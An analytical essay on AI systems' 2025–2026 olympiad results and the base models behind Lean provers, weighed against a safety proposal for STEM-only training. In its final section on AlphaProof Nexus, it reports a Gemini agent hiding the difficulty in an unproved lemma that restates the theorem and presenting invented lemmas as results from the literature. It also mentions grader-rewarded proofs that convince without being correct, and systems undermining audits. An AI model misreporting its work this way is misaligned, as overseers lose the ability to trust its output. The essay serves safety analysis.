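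OpenAI and Google had their proofs graded differently. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, an interview with Wei and his colleagues Sheryl Hsu and Noam Brown, Wei says that OpenAI hired former olympiad medalists. Three of them read each proof, and all three agreed that it was correct. Google submitted its proofs to olympiad coordinators, the officials who grade the students. In *IMO 2024 and 2025*, the blogger vEnhance (2025), who was a coordinator in both years, explains that the organisers write a marking scheme for each problem before the exam, which sets out the points for typical kinds of partial progress.

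People disagree about whether this made Google's result official. One of the contest's problem-setters and graders argues in *IMO 2025* (2025) that claims of official grading are "misrepresentations at best", because asking a few coordinators to check some proofs is different from sending them through channels that all the officials endorse. However, Google's announcement quotes the olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirming the 35 points. The objection also concerns how the proofs were graded, and both companies published them for anyone to check.

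The certificate hardly matters to the question of training. Luong and Lockhart note that the olympiad's review covered only the answers and did not validate Google's "system, processes, or underlying model". Outsiders know only what each maker chose to tell them about how its model was developed.

### General methods and mathematical data

OpenAI stressed that its methods were general. Wei wrote that the model had reached this level "not via narrow, task-specific methodology". Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, called it "an LLM doing math and not a specific formal math system" in a post that a reader quoted on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Hsu told Sequoia Capital that there was nothing "very bespoke to IMO" in the work, which used the same infrastructure as OpenAI's other products. The core team had three people, and their final push lasted about two months.

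Brown's reasons were partly practical. He and Wei had both worked on AI for the board game Diplomacy, and Brown had also worked on poker. Those projects took years and each produced a system that could do only one thing, which no longer seemed a good use of time when AI was improving so quickly. The team avoided Lean for a similar reason. Wei said that informal reasoning applies to far more of the world than can be formalized, and that prose proofs interested the team because they were hard to verify, like many other tasks it cared about. OpenAI was therefore using mathematics to develop abilities that would carry over to other tasks, whereas Hubinger wanted a system whose abilities stayed inside mathematics.

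These statements describe OpenAI's methods better than its data. A general method can still be applied to a very large number of competition problems. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said it did not train the model specifically on olympiad tasks, but the training data could still have included a lot of other mathematics, and OpenAI did not publish its contents.

Google disclosed more. According to Luong and Lockhart, the team further trained this version of Gemini with reinforcement learning techniques that could use more "multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving data". The announcement thanks 50 named experts for data and evaluations. The team also added general tips on olympiad problems to the model's instructions and gave it "access to a curated corpus" of good solutions, which could mean that the model trained on the solutions or could consult them during the contest.

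Gemini remained a general-purpose model after the extra training. Lin and Cheng (2025) report in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* that an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached gold level in this leading programming contest two months after the olympiad. They say the result builds directly on the olympiad one. Breuer (2025), on Google's blog, adds that subscribers to the company's AI Ultra plan could already use a lighter version in the Gemini app. OpenAI's model was further from being a product. Altman described it as an experiment whose techniques would go into later models.

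### Perfect scores in 2026

Two Chinese AI systems received full marks under official grading at the 2026 olympiad in Shanghai. They were dots-note-3.0, from the social media company Xiaohongshu (known in English as RedNote), and Huawei's Celia. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* reports that only seven of the 666 human contestants did the same.

After the students had finished, the companies received the problems and had to submit their solutions to the organisers within a set time. RedNote said the rules banned all human intervention. Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026) explains that this included giving hints, editing answers and choosing between several solutions a system had produced. The grading was separate from the students' competition, and neither company entered the rankings.

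Other perfect scores came from unofficial runs. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the problems to four systems: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, and AxiomProver, a specialised prover from the startup Axiom Math. He reported 42 points for each. The Romanian newspaper Jurnalul (2026) points out that AI agents based on Claude did the grading, a detail that much of the press coverage left out. Claude Fable 5's answers were therefore graded by models from its own family.

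Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents* describes another unofficial run, in which GPT-5.6 Sol again got full marks. Cline, which makes a coding agent, gave every model several attempts and counted the best score on each problem, which can make a large difference. A model with a 60 percent chance of solving each problem on a single attempt has a 0.6⁶, or about 5 percent, chance of a perfect paper. With three attempts at each problem, it has about a 94 percent chance of solving a given problem at least once, and about a 67 percent chance of a perfect paper. The official rules prevented people from selecting attempts this way, though a system could still generate many proofs and pick one itself.

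The unofficial scores are still useful evidence because they belong to models that people can use. Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 are general assistants that their makers offer for writing, programming and everyday questions. Celia, the English name for Huawei's voice assistant Xiaoyi, is also an everyday assistant. Shenzhen Government Online describes it as the core of HarmonyOS, Huawei's operating system for phones and other devices. Of the six systems with perfect scores in the official process or in Das's test, only AxiomProver was built specifically to prove theorems.

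### The usual recipe

Developers usually train a reasoning model in three stages and then give it a lot of computation when it answers. The order of the later stages varies, and developers often repeat or mix them.

The first stage produces a base model, which has learned to continue text. Given an olympiad problem, it may write a solution, or it may write another problem, since problems often come in lists.

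Assistant training teaches the model to answer requests. Developers first fine-tune it on example conversations. Then they typically ask people which of two answers they prefer, train another network to predict those preferences, and use its predictions as the reward for reinforcement learning. This stage explicitly rewards the model for producing answers people approve of, so the model learns about human preferences, the sort of knowledge Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to keep out.

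The third stage is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Suppose the problem is to count the positive divisors of 360. The model writes eight attempts, each with its own working. A simple program compares the final numbers with the correct answer, 24, and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. In GRPO, a common method of this kind, the training procedure then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

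advantage of attempt i = (rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two of the eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The two correct attempts get an advantage of about +1.73 and the six wrong ones about −0.58. Gradient descent makes the words of the correct attempts more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely. If all eight attempts are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, so developers need problems that the model solves only some of the time.

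Over many rounds, models trained in this way learn to write longer working, try a second approach when the first fails and check their results. The reward depends only on the final answer, so an attempt with a mistake in the middle can still earn full credit. Olympiad problems are harder to reward this way because most of their marks are for the proof, which no simple program can compare with a stored answer. Training that relies on a grader instead may favour proofs that are convincing but not necessarily correct. Wei told Sequoia Capital that earlier reinforcement learning had focused on rewards that were easy to verify, and that early progress on tasks without such rewards had made his team optimistic. He did not say where the reward for those tasks came from.

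The last step, longer and parallel reasoning, leaves the model's parameters unchanged. According to Sequoia Capital, the thinking time of OpenAI's models grew roughly a thousandfold in a year, from a tenth of a minute to about a hundred minutes. The model reasons in ordinary language. Brown could not follow the mathematics, but he said he could still tell how an attempt was going because the model wrote "good" a lot when it was confident and used many question marks when it wasn't. In parallel reasoning, a system explores several approaches at once. Deep Think can combine them before answering. OpenAI also used parallel computation with what Brown called a multi-agent component, but he declined to describe it in detail.

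Many systems also check and revise their own drafts. BestHub's *100k‑Token Natural‑Language Reasoning Enables a 30B‑A3B Model to Reach Olympiad Gold Level* describes a small model called SU-01 that writes a proof, checks it for flaws and revises it, all in prose. On the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, its first drafts had a median length of about 106,000 tokens, roughly as long as a novel. It scored 35 points on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems.

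This last step can be enough to turn a mediocre score into gold. *MathArena* (2025) tests models on new competitions so that they cannot have memorized the answers. On the 2025 olympiad, it found that publicly available models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5, scored below 40 percent. Huang and Yang, in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, reached gold level on the same problems with any one of these three models, using carefully written prompts and a loop of checking and refinement. Reinforcement learning had probably already taught the models a good deal of mathematics, but they needed no further training for the olympiad.

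### How much of the recipe the makers have documented

For the two systems with official perfect scores, public documents cover the base models best and contain very little about the mathematical training. RedNote's AI lab released a model related to its olympiad system in August 2026. The model card, dots studio's *dots3-note-prev*, describes a network with 280 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active at a time, that accepts text, images, video and audio. The developers optimized it for "general knowledge and instruction following" as well as for mathematics, programming and long tasks with tools. The card in effect documents general base and assistant training, but it does not list the training data.

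van Weelie (2026), in *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview*, corrects a common misunderstanding about the olympiad result. The perfect score belongs to a branch of this model inside an internal program that generated proofs recursively and used tools to evaluate and improve them. The lab did not release that system. It did describe a reinforcement learning method called TEMPO, which divides a long task into stretches and has the model itself estimate, after each one, how much reward is still to come. The published evidence for TEMPO comes from ARC-AGI-3, a test of abstract reasoning. Whether the lab used it for the olympiad branch, or gave that branch any additional mathematics, was not public when van Weelie wrote, since the promised technical report had not appeared.

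The European Open Source AI Index lists the pretraining data of dots.llm1, an earlier RedNote model from 2025, as undocumented. *Chinese social media platform RedNote releases open source AI model* reports that the company was recruiting people with strong humanities backgrounds so that its technology could better simulate and understand human behaviour. This aim conflicts with Hubinger's proposal, which tries to keep models from learning to model humans.

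Huawei has published the base model but little about how it prepared the model for the olympiad. According to Daily News' *Huawei's Xiaoyi AI Assistant Wins Gold at IMO 2026 with Perfect Score*, the assistant, called Celia in English, is an agent system built on openPangu 2.0 Pro, an open model with 505 billion parameters. Huawei credited the result partly to "tool collaboration", so Celia may have used tools that OpenAI's 2025 model did not have. A separate Daily News article reports that Celia also scored 28.6 out of 30 on the theory exam of the 2026 physics olympiad. This score suggests that any specialization was not limited to mathematics.

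Das's test shows that by 2026 a general assistant could get full marks without its maker preparing a special olympiad version like the one Google had prepared the year before. The test provides no new information about training.

### Verdicts

None of the general language models meets the condition of STEM-only training, which also applies to earlier stages of training. No company published a full list of its training data, but each maker describes its model as general-purpose or offers it as an assistant for everyday subjects. Whether AxiomProver meets the condition depends on which base model Axiom started from.

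The description "an assistant fine-tuned on mathematics" fits some of the language models that reached olympiad gold much better than others.

| Model | Grading | STEM-only training | Is it "an assistant fine-tuned on mathematics"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's experimental model, 2025 | Medalists hired by OpenAI | Not met | Doubtful: a general reasoning model, with the share of mathematics undisclosed |
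| Gemini Deep Think, 2025 | Olympiad coordinators | Not met | Largely: Gemini with extra training on proofs and other reasoning |
| dots-note-3.0, 2026 | Official | Not met | Unknown: a branch of a general model, with any extra training undisclosed |
| Celia, 2026 | Official | Not met | Half: certainly an assistant, but with no mathematical fine-tuning disclosed |
| Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, 2026 | Unofficial | Not met | No: general assistants without a separate mathematics version |

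In the 2026 assistants, the same parameters that produce an olympiad proof also answer questions about a user's tax return, and reinforcement learning on mathematics is part of how the whole model learned to reason. The companies have disclosed nothing to support what the phrase suggests, that a developer could remove the mathematical layer and be left with an ordinary assistant, or keep the layer and discard the assistant.

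## Which base models do the formal-mathematics companies and open provers start from?

The prover developers who have documented their starting point took an existing general language model and trained it further with Lean. In principle, a company that sells only machine-checked proofs could train its prover on mathematics alone, since it doesn't need a model that can write ordinary prose. The clearest records come from open provers, which are models whose parameters anyone can download. The companies disclose much less.

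### One open prover from start to finish

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Prover-V2 in 2025, in versions with 671 billion and 7 billion parameters. The large version started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model behind the company's chatbot at the time. DeepSeek had trained that model on 14.8 trillion tokens of general text, about fifty times the size of the corpus used to train AlphaProof's network.

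The small version descends from a general language model, although it looks more mathematical because it started from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-Base, which DeepSeek had trained on mathematics, code and formal proofs. DeepSeek had made that model from DeepSeekMath, DeepSeekMath from the programming model DeepSeek-Coder 1.5, and DeepSeek-Coder 1.5 from DeepSeek LLM, a general model trained on 2 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. At each stage, the company started with the previous model's parameters and trained them on different data. Hubinger's condition counts earlier training, so neither version meets it.

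A general model may know how a proof goes in prose and still be unable to write it in Lean. DeepSeek therefore asked DeepSeek-V3 to think a theorem through in prose and then write only the main steps in Lean. Lean permits gaps through the word `sorry`, which closes a goal provisionally and leaves a warning. For the statement that n(n + 1) is always even, such a sketch might look like this:

```
theorem t (n : ℕ) : 2 ∣ n * (n + 1) := by
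  have h1 : n % 2 = 0 ∨ n % 2 = 1 := by sorry
  have h2 : n % 2 = 0 → 2 ∣ n * (n + 1) := by sorry
  have h3 : n % 2 = 1 → 2 ∣ n * (n + 1) := by sorry
  exact h1.elim h2 h3
```

The symbol ∣ means "divides", ∨ means "or", and n % 2 is the remainder when n is divided by 2. The first claim is that this remainder is always 0 or 1, and the other two claims cover one case each. The last line combines them, and Lean confirms that the theorem follows if all three claims hold. Each claim then becomes a separate small theorem. A 7-billion-parameter prover, which needs much less compute than DeepSeek-V3, tries to prove it and can use the earlier claims as assumptions.

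DeepSeek looked for theorems that the small prover could not prove whole but could prove when they were split into separate claims. For each theorem, it joined the proofs of these claims into a complete proof and put DeepSeek-V3's prose reasoning before it. From a few hundred such examples, the large model learned to reason in prose before writing Lean. DeepSeek also added the separate claims to the training data as easier practice problems.

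The last stage of training was reinforcement learning. The model attempted 32 proofs of each theorem, and each attempt received a reward of 1 if Lean accepted it and 0 if not. DeepSeek then used the GRPO method to adjust the model toward the successful proofs. Early in this stage, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping the sketch's intermediate claims, because the model tended to drop them. The finished model solved 88.9 percent of the test problems in miniF2F, a Lean benchmark of mostly school-competition problems, and 49 of 658 problems from the Putnam, a much harder contest for university students in North America.

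The final reward, like AlphaProof's, does not depend on human judgment. But the reasoning that this reward refined began with examples from DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek had already trained as an assistant, partly on human preferences.

Unlike AlphaProof, the prover reasons at length and then writes a whole proof, without using tree search. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) notes that provers of this generation sometimes replace explicit search with reasoning inside the model. This makes Hubinger's condition on internal optimization harder to satisfy, because the network now does planning that a hand-written program used to do.

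### Other open provers, and assistants that use Lean directly

Two more of the well-known open provers are built on Qwen, a family of general models from the Chinese company Alibaba. In 2025, the non-profit Numina and Moonshot AI built Kimina-Prover Preview from Qwen2.5-72B. Alibaba trained the Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens. Kimina-Prover's developers taught it to mix prose with fragments of Lean in its reasoning, then used reinforcement learning with Lean as the checker.

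Goedel-Prover-V2, from a team led by researchers at Princeton, started from the 8-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, which Alibaba trained on about 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects. The team generated problems of increasing difficulty and trained the prover to repair its proofs using Lean's error messages. Qwen3-32B had already been through assistant training, so the larger Goedel-Prover-V2 is an assistant fine-tuned on mathematics.

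The base model behind Seed-Prover, from TikTok's owner ByteDance, is less clear. Seed-Prover writes a whole proof and refines it until Lean accepts it, and ByteDance trained it with feedback from Lean. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Seed-Prover 1.5, the successor model, learned to call tools during training and solved 11 of the 12 problems on the 2025 Putnam.

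Newer open provers need far less computation. The French company Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5* (2026) describes a free model that uses only 6 billion parameters at a time and solves 587 of 672 Putnam problems. Mistral AI says it trained the model in three stages: mid-training (usually continued training of a base model on more specialized text), fine-tuning on examples, and reinforcement learning. The model also found five previously unknown bugs when the company tested it on 57 software repositories.

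Some developers no longer train provers and instead give a general assistant access to Lean without changing its parameters. Numina-Lean-Agent, for example, is Anthropic's programming assistant Claude Code with a set of Lean tools. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* reports that Numina-Lean-Agent solved all 12 of the 2025 Putnam problems, one more than Seed-Prover 1.5. The two systems may have used very different amounts of computation, so the difference of one problem means little. Still, developers could evidently compete with specialized provers by then without training their own.

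### What Harmonic discloses about Aristotle

Harmonic has published more than its rivals, but it does not name the model its main prover started from or describe that model's data. *Aristotle* (2025) describes Harmonic's system, which solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with machine-checked proofs. The main prover began as "a pretrained large language model", and the version used on the olympiad problems had more than 200 billion parameters.

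Like AlphaProof, the network learns from Lean proofs that its own search has found. If a statement came with a prose proof, a judge also predicts whether the Lean proof is faithful to it, and Harmonic excludes proofs judged unfaithful from training, even though Lean has verified them.

Aristotle relies on prose much more than AlphaProof does. The model first writes a proof in prose, then breaks it into lemmas (small intermediate theorems) and translates their statements into Lean. A tree search tries to prove the lemmas. If the theorem is still unproved, the model is told which lemmas were proved and revises its plan.

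On one olympiad problem, a draft confused sequences that always decrease with sequences that decrease at some point. The formal stage exposed the mistake, and Aristotle repaired it while keeping the main idea. The model also writes comments in its Lean code. Harmonic had to force this early in training, but later the reward alone was enough to sustain the habit. Since Lean ignores comments, this is fairly good evidence that prose helps the model prove things.

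Harmonic says it combines prose with Lean partly to use the much larger supply of proofs in natural language. This is a strong commercial reason to start from a language model that can already process mathematical English. The ready-made models available to companies were also trained on novels and online arguments, although this use doesn't require such training.

Plane geometry is separate. Aristotle handles it with a solver built on AlphaGeometry's approach.

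Harmonic now sells verification beyond mathematics. CNA's *Robinhood CEO's AI startup Harmonic expands into software, chip design verification* reports that Harmonic's Aristotle system can check software written in C and chip designs written in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. DIII-D, an American fusion laboratory, said that Aristotle rebuilt part of its reactor-control software in four hours from a research paper and a 254-word prompt. A system for this market has to either understand what customers want from their software or depend on someone who can state it exactly.

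Long research proofs were still difficult for Aristotle in mid-2026. *LeanMarathon* (2026) tested it on formalizing two papers. After more than 40 hours on one, Aristotle had left gaps at the two deepest steps. After more than 24 hours on the other, it had produced 24 lines whose only theorem was unproved. The system that *LeanMarathon* introduces completed both formalizations.

### Axiom Math and Math Inc.

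Axiom Math, founded in California in 2025, calls its prover, AxiomProver, an "autonomous multi-agent ensemble" in *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*, meaning that several models work together. The company's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that AxiomProver solved all 12 problems on the 2025 Putnam, eight of them within the exam time. It discusses the proofs at length but does not name a base model. The company promises a technical report.

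The only account of where those models came from is second-hand. It is ZenML's *Formal Verification and Verified AI for Mathematical Reasoning at Scale*, a software vendor's summary that apparently draws on an interview with Axiom's chief executive, Carina Hong. According to ZenML, Axiom starts from off-the-shelf foundation models, preferring open ones that are good at both code and natural language, and then gives them further training and reinforcement learning on Lean. If this is right, AxiomProver fails the STEM-only training condition for the same reason as the open provers.

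Other descriptions are consistent with this account but don't confirm it. Mehta writes in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that the company trained its own models to be good at mathematics. Schneidman, Xin and Cummins (2026), who work at Axiom, say that the company uses its Lean-checking service to train its "in-house AI models". A company can train its own models in this sense starting from somebody else's parameters.

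AxiomProver can work from a prose statement without a solution. For *Record compositions of alternating permutations and noncommutative symmetric functions* (2026), mathematicians gave it one file containing three theorems. It wrote the statements in Lean and then proved them. People wrote the paper, and they warn that AxiomProver's proofs may not resemble the paper's explanation at first glance.

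Axiom also cares how its output looks to people. In 2026 its agents translated the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages on algebraic geometry and related subjects, into about 16 million lines of Lean. Mehta reports that one of Axiom's Lean experts taught the agents a human sense of taste at first, and Hong says they later picked it up on their own. Taste matters in a library that others build on, because Lean accepts clumsy definitions as well as elegant ones. But a system that learns taste is learning what people approve of, even if only in the design of mathematical code.

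Hong's intended market is code, and hardware verification is another target. Latent Space's *Scaling Past Informal AI* (2026) reports that Axiom's system solved 187 of 189 tasks on Verina, a benchmark that asks for a program and a proof that it works. The Indian Express' *AI writes buggy code. A Silicon Valley startup wants to fix it* (2026) says the technology applied what it learned from mathematical proofs to software.

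Less is known about Math Inc.'s Gauss. Its best-known work concerns sphere packing, the problem of packing equal spheres as densely as possible. Maryna Viazovska won a Fields Medal for solving it in eight dimensions. Human mathematicians had prepared a detailed plan for formalizing her proof and written about 20,000 lines of Lean. *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (2026) reports that Gauss finished the main theorem in five days and brought the total to about 80,000 lines. For the 24-dimensional case, Gauss worked from the original paper.

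These results show that Gauss can follow a long mathematical text written for people, which suggests that it contains a large language model. Neither its base model nor Math Inc.'s training method appears to be public.

Newer companies divide the work between language models and conventional programs in other ways. Lanyon AI (2026), which targets aerospace and nuclear engineering, uses a language model to write a formal specification. Symbolic methods then expand it into code and a proof at the same time. AlphaGeometry has a similar division between a language model that generates suggestions and a program that carries out the deductions.

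### AlphaProof as a tool for Gemini

In 2024, general Gemini models supplied AlphaProof with training problems and candidate answers, and AlphaProof wrote the proofs. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Google DeepMind system, AlphaProof Nexus, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro writes the proof and AlphaProof is an optional tool.

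A user supplies a Lean file that states the theorem and has `sorry` where the proof should be. Markers in the file show which parts the system may change, so that it cannot make the theorem easier. Gemini writes out its reasoning in prose and edits the file, and Lean then tries to compile the result. If that fails, the error message goes into Gemini's next turn. If a session ends with gaps in the proof, Gemini adds a comment with the lessons from that session, and the next session starts from there.

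Tsoukalas and colleagues built four agents around this loop. Agent A, the basic one, runs independent copies of it. Agent B can also send unproved steps to AlphaProof, which proves the step, disproves it, or reports failure. In agent C, the copies share a database of unfinished proofs. Lean can only accept or reject these, not rank them, so a cheaper Gemini model compares them for plausibility, clarity and novelty. The resulting Elo ratings, like those used in chess, influence which unfinished proofs later copies build on. Agent D uses both AlphaProof and the shared database.

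One of its successes was Problem 125 in an online catalogue of questions posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators. The problem concerns sums of two whole numbers, one that uses only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 and one that uses only those digits in base 4. The question is whether these sums make up at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers up to N, however large N is.

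In the run that Tsoukalas and colleagues illustrate, Gemini chose the strategy and AlphaProof did short, well-defined jobs within it. An earlier plan was based on the answer being yes, but Gemini changed the statement's answer to no and sketched a proof. AlphaProof filled in everything except the central lemma, which Gemini called "too monolithic" and split into simpler ones, using places where a power of 3 lies close to a power of 4. After several more edits, AlphaProof proved all the remaining pieces.

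Agent D attempted 353 problems from the catalogue and solved nine, including two questions that had been open for 56 years. Two of the nine were variants of the catalogue's main questions. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. Gemini had translated those conjectures into Lean, so the agent had to start by checking the first few terms of each sequence against its formal definition. People then reviewed the successful cases to confirm that the translations were correct and the results new.

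Tsoukalas and colleagues later ran the simpler agents on the nine Erdős problems. The basic agent solved all nine without AlphaProof. Agent D was two to five times cheaper than the basic agent on two of the harder problems, 125 and 138, but cost about twice as much on the other four in the main comparison. Adding AlphaProof to the basic agent made little difference on four of these six problems and saved money on the other two.

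Neither AlphaProof alone, in its tree-search mode, nor the basic agent with smaller Gemini models solved any of the nine problems. The comparison is limited because the nine are the problems agent D solved, and because plain tree search omits the days of extra training per problem that AlphaProof needed for its best olympiad results. Even so, the failures suggest that most of the ability came from the large general model. Tsoukalas and colleagues describe a shift from specialized systems toward simple loops around more capable language models.

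The general model also brought its own failings. Tsoukalas and colleagues examined the drafts that the Gemini rater had scored highest on problems agent D had failed to solve. They found that the agent often put the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the theorem in different words, even when instructed not to. In other drafts, it described lemmas it had invented as established results from the literature. Lean did not accept any of these drafts as proofs because the lemmas were still unproved.

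### Lineages and verdicts

Aristotle's base model is "not disclosed" on a strict reading, but Aristotle very probably fails the condition too. A language model with more than 200 billion parameters trained only on mathematics would be unusual enough to advertise, and Harmonic has made no such claim. The verdict on AxiomProver depends on ZenML's account.

| System | Base model | Training signal for proving | STEM-only training |
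|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 671B | DeepSeek-V3-Base | Reasoning examples from DeepSeek-V3, then Lean | Not met |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 7B | DeepSeek LLM, by way of coding and mathematics models | Examples from the larger prover, then Lean | Not met |
| Kimina-Prover Preview | Qwen2.5-72B | Lean | Not met |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | Qwen3, 8B and 32B | Proof and repair examples, then Lean | Not met |
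| Seed-Prover | Unclear | Lean | Not disclosed |
| Numina-Lean-Agent | Claude, unchanged | No further training | Not met |
| Aristotle | Unnamed language model | Lean, with a judge filtering some proofs | Not disclosed |
| AxiomProver | Off-the-shelf models, according to ZenML | Lean | Not met, if ZenML is right |
| Gauss | Unknown | Unknown | Not disclosed |
| AlphaProof Nexus | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with AlphaProof as an optional tool | No further training of Gemini reported | Not met |

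## What knowledge of people and of itself does a prover keep from its base model?

Most provers whose origins are public began as general language models, so they started with a great deal of knowledge about people. But Hubinger's condition applies to the finished system, and heavy training on Lean proofs might have removed much of that knowledge. Whether a prover still has it depends partly on how we define having knowledge.

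Knowledge is latent if the network's parameters contain it, whether or not the network ever expresses it. It is elicitable if a prompt can bring it out, and it is used if it affects how the network proves theorems. Suppose a prover's parameters encode the fact that examiners like neat answers. This latent knowledge is also elicitable if the prover answers sensibly when asked what examiners like. The prover is using the knowledge if it tries small whole numbers first because a problem looks like an exam question, and it might do so even if it could no longer say in English what examiners like.

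Kumar and Garrabrant's worries about human models depend on whether a system's knowledge of people is used, elicitable or latent. A system undermines an audit only if it uses what it knows about the reviewers. Someone who wants the system's help manipulating a colleague must be able to elicit its knowledge of people. Purely latent knowledge matters mainly because later training or an unusual input might bring it out.

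### What mathematical training removes

How much else a model forgets depends heavily on whether it is trained by supervised fine-tuning, in which it imitates worked solutions, or by reinforcement learning. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 open models tuned for reasoning. Most of the models that did well in mathematics had not transferred their gains to other subjects, and the tuning method was a better predictor of transfer than the model's size or architecture.

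Those models also differed in their data, so Huan and colleagues ran a controlled experiment with one base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, and one set of mathematics problems. In the reinforcement learning run, the model earned a reward for each correct final answer. For supervised fine-tuning, the larger Qwen3-32B wrote solutions to the same problems, and the base model learned to imitate those that reached the right answer. They ran the fine-tuning twice, once with solutions from Qwen3-32B's long "thinking" mode and once with solutions from its ordinary mode.

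| Model | Average score in mathematics | Average score on non-reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 27.7 | 45.7 |
| After reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 53.2 |
| After fine-tuning on "thinking" solutions | 49.8 | 21.1 |
| After fine-tuning on ordinary solutions | 32.3 | 29.0 |

The non-reasoning tasks were answering questions in a conversation, judging common-sense statements about time, following instructions, and recognising made-up content. Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone slightly raised the model's average score on these tasks. Fine-tuning on "thinking" solutions taught it almost as much mathematics but more than halved its average score on the non-reasoning tasks.

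Huan and colleagues also calculate a transferability index, which is the average relative gain on the other tasks divided by the average relative gain in mathematics, times 100. On the non-reasoning tasks, it was +29 for the reinforcement learning model and −41 and −250 for the two fine-tuned models. These figures overstate the contrast, because nearly nine-tenths of the reinforcement learning model's relative gain came from one test on which the base model had scored only 10 percent, and the model with the −250 score had it partly because it gained little in mathematics.

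The fine-tuned models may also have lost less knowledge than their scores imply. The test of recognising made-up content asks for a yes-or-no judgement, so random guessing would score about 50 percent. The model fine-tuned on "thinking" solutions scored 2.3, probably because it failed to answer in the expected form. Even the base model, which scored 35.7, must often have failed in this way. Huan and colleagues also measured how far each model's internal activity on these tasks had moved from the base model's. The average shift was almost the same after reinforcement learning (36.9) as after fine-tuning on "thinking" solutions (38.2), although the two models' scores were 32 points apart. The measure is crude, since it reduces a whole layer's activity to two numbers, but the result fits the idea that much of the knowledge was still there.

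*RL's Razor* looks for a general rule behind such results. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution P differs from another, Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log(P(x) / Q(x))

The sum runs over all possible outputs x. If Q gives each of two words a probability of one half and P gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is about 0.37. If P and Q agree, it is zero. According to *RL's Razor* (2025), the divergence between the tuned model and its base model on the new task reliably predicts how much the tuned model forgets on old tasks. Reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it usually finds a solution closer to what the model already does. A model fine-tuned to imitate the outputs of one trained by reinforcement learning forgot just as little.

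*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also finds that supervised fine-tuning causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning, but it qualifies the explanation. In a simplified setting with bell curves, supervised fine-tuning could forget less when the starting model had a single peak. Reinforcement learning forgot less when there were several peaks, which is probably closer to a language model with many different skills.

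This means that reinforcement learning on mathematics probably removed very little knowledge from the general assistants that reached olympiad gold. The effect on dedicated provers is harder to judge because their developers typically fine-tune them on large collections of Lean proofs before any reinforcement learning. The tests in these experiments don't cover human beliefs or the model itself, so any conclusion about either kind of knowledge is inferred from general ability.

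### A lost skill that came back after 100 examples

The larger version of Goedel-Prover-V2 lost most of its base model's ability to call tools, which means writing a request in a fixed format for another program to carry out. Its developers fine-tuned the base model, Qwen3-32B, on about 1.8 million examples of formal mathematics and then used reinforcement learning on Lean alone. *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (Chung, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested both models on a benchmark covering things like weather services and databases. Qwen3-32B made the right call 89.4 percent of the time. The prover did so 4.6 percent of the time after fine-tuning and 18.1 percent after reinforcement learning.

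*RL's Razor* would predict that a prover loses much of its base model's knowledge of people and of itself. When Qwen3-32B wrote Lean proofs for one large set of problems, only about 0.4 percent of them compiled, so a model that writes good Lean has to behave very differently from its base.

Chung and colleagues first tried to recover tool calling by blending the prover's parameters with Qwen3-32B's in various proportions. As Qwen's share rose, tool calling returned but the model became worse at proving theorems. The blends began to mention tools at a much lower Qwen share than they needed to call them correctly.

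They then fine-tuned the prover for 128 passes over 100 examples of using a search tool to find theorems in Mathlib. Qwen3-32B did the searching in these examples, and the prover wrote the final proofs. Accuracy on the general benchmark rose from 4.6 to 83.8 percent, although every example concerned Lean and used a different format from the benchmark's. Using 18,000 examples instead of 100 brought no further improvement.

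Chung and colleagues conclude that specialization had suppressed the prover's tool-calling skill without destroying it. In the terms used here, the skill was latent but barely elicitable, since the prover failed even when the prompt explicitly told it to use tools. They argue that a model learning from scratch would have needed more data and would not have transferred the skill so easily to another format. That seems right, though comparing the prover with a model that had never learned to call tools would have made the case stronger. A fixed format is also unusually easy to relearn.

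The recovery was incomplete, as the prover regained the ability to call tools much faster than the judgement about when not to call them. The benchmark includes requests for which none of the available tools is suitable, so the right response is not to call one. Qwen3-32B got 80 percent of these right, while the retrained prover got only 21.7 percent, probably because its 100 training examples all involved a useful search.

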